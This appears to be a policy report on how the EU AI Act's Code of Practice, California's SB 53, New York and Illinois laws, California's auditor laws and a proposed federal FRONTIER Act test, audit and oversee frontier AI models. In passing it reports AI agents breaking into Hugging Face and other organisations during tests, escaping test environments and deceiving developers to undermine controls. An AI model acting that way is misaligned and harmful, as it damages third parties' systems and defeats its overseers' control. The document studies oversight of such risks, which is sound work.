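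After release, a signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. It therefore can't veto publication, which some early audits allowed developers to do.

The developer sends the AI Office an unredacted report by the day of release. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim report gives the main reasons for releasing the model. The public could be using a model for three weeks before officials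 have seen all the results.

Signatories to the Code promise not to release a model if they find its risks unacceptable, which is something like requiring the model to pass a test. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and judges whether its own model meets that standard. The Commission can disagree and step in, usually after the model is on the market.

### A small upgrade to a tested model

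Developers release new versions far more often than they train new models from scratch, and a full round of tests for each would be slow and expensive. The Code therefore relaxes its requirements for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which the developer compares with a "safe reference model" that it already understands well.

Imagine that a developer has fully tested a model called A and sent its report to the AI Office. Four months later, it trains A further to improve its work with spreadsheets and computer code, and plans to release the result as A.1. The developer's benchmarks give these invented scores:

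| Benchmark | A | A.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70% | 71% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 62% | 62% |
| Cyberattacks | 40% | 47% |
| Abilities relevant to loss of control | 30% | 30% |
| Manipulation | 55% | 55% |

A.1 doesn't need a new notification, because the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat everything a developer builds from the same large training run as the same model. But if a deliberate change materially undermines the earlier argument that A's risks were acceptable, the developer must complete a new full assessment and update its report before releasing the change. The seven-point rise in hacking ability probably undermines that argument enough to require a new assessment. The developer can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still valid.

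It then considers the concession separately for each danger, and A.1 qualifies if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. A.1's scores for general ability and for that danger must be no higher than A's, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that adds no material risk. And the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially.

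A.1 could meet these conditions for everything except cyberattacks, because the extra point of general ability is probably minor. The developer would then need outside evaluators only for hacking, and they might take about four weeks. If the hacking score had stayed at 40%, A.1 could have gone on sale without any outside evaluation. The developer would also not have had to publish a summary of its report or provide the update that the Code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models.

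The concession mainly removes outside scrutiny, since the developer still has to run its own tests and explain to the AI Office why the two versions are similar. This frees scarce evaluators for the models that need them most, but it relies on lightweight benchmarks that can miss a change in behavior, as standard benchmarks did when researchers made models sound warmer. The third condition would exclude such an upgrade from the concession only if the developer knew that the model's behavior had changed.

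Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest a middle course in which outside evaluators get more access after larger upgrades. For a minor update, they could question the model and examine its answers. After a significant jump in ability, they would also see some of its internal workings, and after a very large one they would have full access. Basic access for every upgrade would cost more than the Code's exemption, but it would give outsiders a chance to notice what the developer's benchmarks had missed.

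### The lesson from medical devices

American law has long had a similar shortcut for medical devices. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can sell a new device once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers often don't need to run a clinical trial.

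The weakness is that the earlier device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, and so on back to products that were on sale before Congress created the system in 1976. Many small changes can add up to a large one. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, through this procedure without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after an unusually high number of patients needed a second operation.

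AI upgrades could drift in the same way. Suppose a developer treats a rise of two percentage points on a hacking benchmark as minor, and compares each version only with the one before. After ten upgrades, a model that started at 40% would score

$$40 + 10 \times 2 = 60\%,$$

and no single comparison would have shown a rise of more than two points. If the developer instead compared every version with the original, the second upgrade would already be four points higher and would fail.

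The Code comes close to requiring this second method. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office. If A.1 skipped outside evaluation of a danger because A.1 was similar to A, it shouldn't serve as the reference for that danger when the developer releases A.2. A developer could argue that A.1 did complete the process, since the Code excused it from the missing part. But if a reference model loses its status, the Code requires the developer to complete the "previously exempted" parts for any model that relied on it, which implies that those parts were still incomplete. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

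The developer must also leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors. If it can no longer treat A as safe, it has six months to find another suitable reference or do all the work it skipped for A.1. That is a long time if someone has just discovered that A is dangerous. But the Code's other rules still apply during those months, so a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable has to restrict or withdraw the model.

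One exception resembles the treatment of old medical devices. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception matters less for AI than for hip implants because models improve quickly. A flagship model from late 2026 would score well above any model sold before July 2025, so it couldn't use one as its reference.

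The Code is therefore stricter than the American rule in what it lets a new product be compared with, but more lenient about who decides. The FDA has to accept the comparison before the device goes on sale, whereas an AI developer makes the comparison itself and explains it to the AI Office. The Code also doesn't set a numerical threshold for a "minor" or "material" change. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether a two-point rise is minor, and a company in a hurry has a reason to decide that it is.

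### The Commission's first months of enforcement

Developers had a year to adapt before the Commission could enforce the rules, and those with models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For other models, the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and order changes. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

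The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

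By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

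The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg dates this approach to October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared on the 14th of that month. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had sent both companies more questions on 6 November. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission had sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November.

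In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies. It had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

Any case would have to address whether the Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts some research. Some lawyers say the Act doesn't cover models that aren't yet on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.

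That answer is narrower than the Commission's own guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its large training run and developers must assess its risks continuously from then on. If the Commission waits for an escape, it can punish a careless test but can't do much to prevent one. Bloomberg's sources suggested a better argument, that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, which would make the poor assessment the breach and the escape evidence of it.

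### Is the burden too heavy, or the checking too light?

Developers can complain that the Act covers too many models and imposes too many requirements on each one. The experts who drafted the Code share the first concern. A threshold that covered a handful of models in 2024 may soon cover those of companies well behind the leaders, which could have to run expensive tests for dangers that better models already pose. The Act allows such a company to contest the presumption, but each case requires work by both the company and the Commission. Raising the threshold would be simpler, though it could exempt a model that had become dangerous through better methods rather than more computation. The Commission would then have to find that model and designate it individually.

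The second complaint is that a long outside evaluation ties up the developer's staff and can disrupt a release. Evaluators who see a model's internal workings might also leak them or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these problems but say that other industries handle similar ones with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and a single member of staff who coordinates the visit. Developers can also let evaluators run certain deeper tests without handing over a copy of the model.

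These costs are small compared with what the largest companies spend on models, but they are harder for a start-up to bear. The Code therefore lets small and medium-sized firms submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. It still calls for them to assess the same dangers, which is sensible because a biological weapon is just as harmful if a small company's model helped to make it.

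There is better evidence for the opposite criticism, that outsiders can't check enough. The Code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means for a given model. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluator Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, far less than the Code's 20 business days. The Code also defines "best practice" as what developers accept as best, so an industry with low standards could keep the minimum low. It does generally ask for the "state of the art", which goes further. But Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and without one, officials will find it hard to prove that a particular test falls short.

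The AI Office may not have enough staff to argue the point. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A year earlier, the experts who drafted the Code had asked for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. UK AISI already has more than 100, though it enforces no law. The experts blamed the shortage on slow recruitment and low pay as well as small budgets.

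The Commission has a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Part-time experts can advise on difficult cases, but they are a poor substitute for staff who can read every report and repeat the important tests.

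The summer's incidents show how much the system depends on the developers. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can be fined for hiding an incident, but it can't report one it never noticed.

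These arguments support staffing the AI Office better more than they support abandoning the duty to test. Even a small office can demand an unredacted report and open a case if the report is false, which CAISI has no legal power to do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged European leaders to support full enforcement. They have reason to worry about political pressure, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

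A developer can also avoid most of these duties by not offering a model in Europe. The EU is a large market, so few companies would withhold a product for the general public there. But the most dangerous models often go first to a few trusted users. Anthropic, for example, limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. Someone who stole such a model could still use it against a European hospital, and the AI Office might never have received a report on what it could do.

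## Published tests and outside audits in California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked researchers for advice on a better law. They suggested that California trust developers to design their own safety practices but verify their claims. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, put part of that advice into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish rules for testing their models, follow those rules and publish a summary of the results. It does not set a test that a model must pass, so a developer can release a model that tested badly if its own rules allow it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois also requires an annual outside audit.

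### Which developers and dangers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. If a developer used 8×10^25 operations on the first run and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be

$$8 \times 10^{25} + 3 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26},$$

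and the law would apply. This deals with one of the objections that Brundage and colleagues raised to compute thresholds, though the computation a model uses while it answers still doesn't count.

Every developer of such a model has some duties, but the duties about testing apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd way to decide who must explain their tests, because a new laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a model above the threshold while its revenue was still under the limit. It would then have to publish only basic facts with each release, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

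The law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
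- evading the control of its developer or user

As written, the second item seems not to cover a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid but supervises the model throughout. This gap is strange, since much of the concern about Mythos was about what skilled hackers could do with it. The list also omits large-scale manipulation, which the EU's Code includes.

The definition is stricter about information that people could get elsewhere. A developer can disregard what its model reveals if the same information is publicly available in much the same form, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model, such as a competitor's. This rule avoids the shifting baseline in Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks.

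### What a large developer must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses the approach. A developer could probably satisfy the item on outside evaluators by writing that it consults them when its managers see a need.

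The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that had promised to pause dangerous development, as Anthropic once did, could drop the promise without anyone's permission, and the public might not find out for a month.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day they release it. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many companies publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Giving a model to a few trusted users counts as a release, unless they are using it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company therefore couldn't avoid the duty with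 a staged release like Mythos Preview's.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that the redactions were justified.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the state attorney general can sue a large developer for making a banned statement, failing to publish or report what it should, or breaking its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue. The EU's maximum fine is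 at least 3% of annual revenue.

### What the state learns in private

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This gives the state some information about models before release, a stage at which the European Commission has been reluctant to apply its own rules. However, the summaries are confidential, and how much they contain depends on how much the developer has assessed.

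Developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The theft of a model does not itself count as an incident unless it results in death or bodily injury, so a company might not have to report a theft until someone had used the stolen copy to hurt people.

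Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An episode like the Hugging Face break-in would probably have to fit a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to undermine its controls. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer first judges whether an incident meets these conditions, and may reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

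From January 2027, the office will produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. It will anonymize and combine the information, which protects companies' secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular developer is getting safer.

Employees may know about dangers that never appear in a published report. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,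 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53, but an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law has less protection.

### New York follows, and Illinois adds an audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York's approach at first differed markedly from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties, but the amendment, signed in March 2026, aligned the two.

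Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. This similarity saves companies from writing a separate framework for each state, but it also lets a weakness in California's approach spread to other states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress could still override the state laws.

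Illinois is stricter than California about reporting incidents. Developers must report them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

The larger difference is that Illinois makes large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The public gets a redacted summary of the audit, and the emergency management agency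 and attorney general get the full report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

Illinois's law fills a gap in California's because an outside auditor will see what the developer removed from its public documents. The auditor can also discover that a company never ran a test it claimed to have run. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification.

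### How a weak framework can pass

The auditor verifies whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework duties, not whether its model is safe. A hypothetical developer, Larkspur, illustrates how much the two can differ.

Larkspur, which has $2 billion in revenue, says in its framework that it will give every new model a 100-question multiple-choice exam on microbiology and add safeguards against biological misuse if the model scores 95 or more. A manager must approve the result before release. The company will consider hiring outside evaluators "where appropriate". The framework is just as brief on the other matters the law requires it to address.

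Larkspur's next model scores 91. The manager signs the form, decides that outside evaluators aren't needed this time, and releases the model without the safeguards. The transparency report accurately gives the score and discloses that no outsiders took part.

The auditor then compares each promise in the framework with the company's records. She checks that the exam had 100 questions, that the model scored 91 and that the manager signed before the release date. She also finds a note of the decision about outside evaluators. The records match the framework, so Larkspur passes.

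Suppose a team of biologists had spent two weeks with the model. They might have found that it could diagnose a novice's failed experiment from a photograph and explain how to fix it. The exam couldn't have revealed this because it tests knowledge, not practical help. Larkspur's framework didn't require testing by biologists, so omitting it is not a breach. A diligent auditor might recommend a better test, and state officials would see the recommendation, but Larkspur wouldn't have failed the audit for using the exam.

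A more careful rival might do worse in its audit. Suppose it promises four weeks of expert testing for each model and once stops after three. Its auditor has to record a deviation, even though the rival learned far more about its model than Larkspur did. The auditor could still decide that the rival had substantially complied. But enforcing a company's promises gives it a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones, and the rival's lawyers may advise it to promise three weeks next time, or to replace the number with "adequate".

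Compliance audits are easier to staff than tests for biological dangers, because checking dates, scores and signatures takes fewer specialists, who are scarce. An audit can also make a good framework much more valuable, because outsiders can rely on the developer to follow it. But it does little to improve a bad framework. To address bad frameworks, lawmakers would have to set minimum standards for the tests or have the outside auditor test the model as well as check the paperwork.

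### California's outside verifiers and auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which address who is qualified to do this work. Neither law requires AI developers to hire anyone to do it.

SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what they must show, and when they can lose the designation. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

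A developer may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, though an IVO that wants to be hired again next year still has a subtler incentive to please the developer.

The enacted law expressly does not require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. It does give them one modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle the case. A developer might therefore pay for an audit to help persuade a court that it had been careful. Since an audit alone doesn't protect the company from liability, a court can still ask what the auditor examined.

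AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether companies' internal controls comply with state law. The state must open a public registry of these auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date it will be illegal to offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Developers can still choose whether to have an audit, unless another law requires one.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which has detailed rules on auditor independence. A registered auditor can't evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's testing programme couldn't later audit that programme. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit while working for the developer must wait 12 months before joining the audit. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the developer during an audit.

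Earlier versions would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final text has no such rule, so an auditor can apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to be lenient, even though the ban on discussing jobs during the audit makes a corrupt bargain harder.

An auditor's report to the developer must include the evidence for its results, suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and describe what the auditor couldn't examine. The last item is especially useful because it would tell a reader if, for instance, the developer had withheld its test logs. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer, not to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet many of these rules by following their profession's standards. That makes sense for checking records,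 but an accountancy licence is little evidence that someone can test a model for dangerous abilities.

The two laws will take effect alongside the others over several years:

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect; Illinois bans false safety statements and requires annual disclosures of ownership and contacts |
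| 1 January 2028 | Illinois requires frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and annual audits; California's criteria for IVOs fall due |
| 1 January 2029 | California requires auditors to register |

Illinois will therefore need competent auditors just as California finishes deciding how to recognise them, and a year before California's registry becomes compulsory. Companies can already seek independent testing of their AI, according to CIO Dive. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the two bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

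### Carnegie's advice after the first year

*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, draws lessons from SB 53 for officials who have to carry out such laws. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published it in November 2026. Singer and his colleagues see the law as a response to the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues described. California doesn't yet know which rules would work, so it makes companies produce evidence that could inform better ones.

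That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, provided the evidence is good enough to learn from. The Carnegie report covers several decisions that will affect the quality of that evidence, including which companies the law should apply to, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. Singer and his colleagues expect the early choices to shape how California manages these risks for years.

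By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold works well for companies trying to tell in advance, but less well for outsiders, who have difficulty measuring a developer's computation. The legislature would have to pass any changes the department recommends.

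Singer and his colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The advice on incidents matters most in the short term. SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly, so officials could miss thefts and escapes that caused no injuries but could have been early signs of something worse. SB 53 also has no separate category for automated AI research, so a developer would have to treat it as a route to one of the three listed dangers, such as a model evading control.

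The writers had considerable expertise, and after working on the report several moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject. One now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. These later moves are no reason to dismiss their advice, but they are another sign of how few independent experts there are.

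Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries about internal use, and the attorney general can sue, but the law doesn't direct any agency to test models or routinely inspect a company's records. Carnegie also describes SB 53 as giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, which overstates what the law provides. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is more accurate in objecting that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

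### Does publication change what companies do?

John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. UK AISI's experience supports this view, since models soon outgrew its cyber tests. A duty to publish whatever tests a company uses doesn't go out of date in the same way. Supporters of these laws don't claim that a published framework makes a model safe.

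The laws also apply to companies that would rather not publish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53 mostly writes into law what the major companies already say they do, which holds competitors to the same standard. xAI faced no penalty under SB 53 when it released Grok 4 without a model card, but a large developer that released a new frontier model with no safety information today could face one.

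Yet a law that mostly writes down existing practice is unlikely to change the leading companies much. In 2026, with SB 53 in force, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still broke into other organisations' systems during tests. There is no evidence on whether the law prevented other such incidents. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but the reasons it gave don't show that the publication requirement led to the pause.

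Some evidence suggests that companies report less than lawmakers hope. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents in 2026, one at RubyGems in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first, and had not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may partly explain this. These cases concern European law, but California's reporting duty also depends on a narrow definition that developers apply to themselves.

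Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the text of SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague agreement with the ones it selected. The comparison helps identify gaps in the statute, but it cannot measure whether the law changes developers' behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

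Disclosure probably has the most effect on companies that used to publish the least. For the others, its effect depends on whether readers can tell a demanding test from an easy one, which a summary of results may not let them do. Under SB 53, a developer can summarise a test without giving details such as the number of attempts and the token limit, which UK AISI published for its test of Mythos. The legislature could require such details, with an exception for anything that would help an attacker. Larkspur would then have to disclose that it had tested for biological weapons with a multiple-choice exam, and its customers and competitors could judge how demanding that test was.

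## The FRONTIER Act: duties that grow with the size of the developer

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 to replace much of this state legislation with a federal law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep the published frameworks and compliance audits, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO, which California leaves optional. The Commerce Department would gain an emergency power to suspend a model.

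### Three tiers

The bill applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. A developer's tier depends on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A developer moves up a tier only if it passes the thresholds for both, and it keeps the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
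|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| 2. Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| 3. Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

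Three invented developers, each with a model above the computation threshold, show how the tiers work. Fenwick, a young laboratory, has spent $2 billion and earned $20 million. That is twice the minimum spending for tier two, but its low revenue keeps it in tier one. Larkspur, the company with the microbiology exam, has earned $4 billion and spent $3 billion, so it is in tier two. It would stay there even if it belonged to a supermarket chain with $300 billion in revenue, because it hasn't spent enough on AI for tier three. Marlowe has earned $40 billion and spent $50 billion, which puts it in tier three.

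The revenue threshold for tier two averages less than $17 million a year. California's main duties start above $500 million a year, the same threshold as in an earlier draft of the federal bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The new threshold would therefore cover some well-funded laboratories that California's does not.

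Fenwick would still have little to disclose about safety, as under California's law. Its transparency report must cover any risk assessment it made under a safety framework, but as a tier-one developer it doesn't need to have a framework.

The duty to report incidents is much stronger, and it applies to all three companies. A developer has 72 hours to report the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, interprets loss of control to include any model breaking out of its testing environment. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could dispute that reading. Even so, a developer would find it harder to keep an episode like the Hugging Face break-in secret than it would under California's law.

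The federal minimum requirements could also fix Larkspur's weak framework. If they called for hands-on testing by biologists, a multiple-choice exam would no longer be enough. However, the sponsors' summary of the bill says that frameworks must meet these requirements, but the section that imposes the duty and the fines doesn't mention them. Adding a cross-reference to that section would fix the omission.

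### What a verifier would have to judge

Larkspur's auditor would check whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework. Marlowe's IVO would have to decide whether Marlowe's framework, management and safeguards were adequate. The bill defines adequacy as enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

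If $B$ is the expected benefit, $q$ the probability of a catastrophe and $D$ the damage it would do, a model with one possible catastrophe meets the standard when

$$B > q \times D.$$

Suppose Marlowe's model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits, and the catastrophe would do $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage equals the expected benefits when $q$ is 1%, so the IVO must decide whether the true probability is above or below that. Marlowe's staff might estimate 0.2% and an outside biologist 3%. Testing the model can inform the estimate but can't settle it, because the risk depends on more than the model's abilities. Compliance questions are easier to settle, since an auditor can check whether a manager signed a form by looking at it.

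The benefits are no easier to measure. Someone has to forecast how many medicines the model will help discover and put a value on the lives they save. Marlowe has the best information for this and gains from a high estimate.

The standard can also excuse a developer from using a cheap safeguard. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, the expected loss is $10 billion, and Marlowe meets the standard. A $100 million safeguard that cut the probability to 0.1% would be well worth its cost, because it would reduce the expected loss by $8 billion. But Marlowe doesn't need it to meet the standard, and under the bill the IVO is to recommend only the actions necessary to meet the standard.

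Weighing benefits avoids demanding zero failures, as some officials seemed to do with Fable. The Under Secretary, who must set minimum requirements for assessments, could improve the standard by requiring IVOs to report a range of probabilities and the assumptions behind it. The Act would probably need an amendment to require developers to adopt any safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

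The IVO must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften a finding before officials see it. After a regular report, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is enough.

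Marlowe could still reject the recommendations and release the model. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file the required reports, but none for releasing a model that the IVO found inadequate. The Under Secretary must write rules about when corrective action is mandatory, and these might fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill lets companies weigh the costs and benefits and decide whether to release a dangerous model. The objection about weighing costs and benefits overlooks the IVO's role for the largest developers. ARI is right that companies decide on release, unless the danger is imminent enough for an emergency order.

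### Licences, pay and independence

An organisation that wants to be an IVO must send the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

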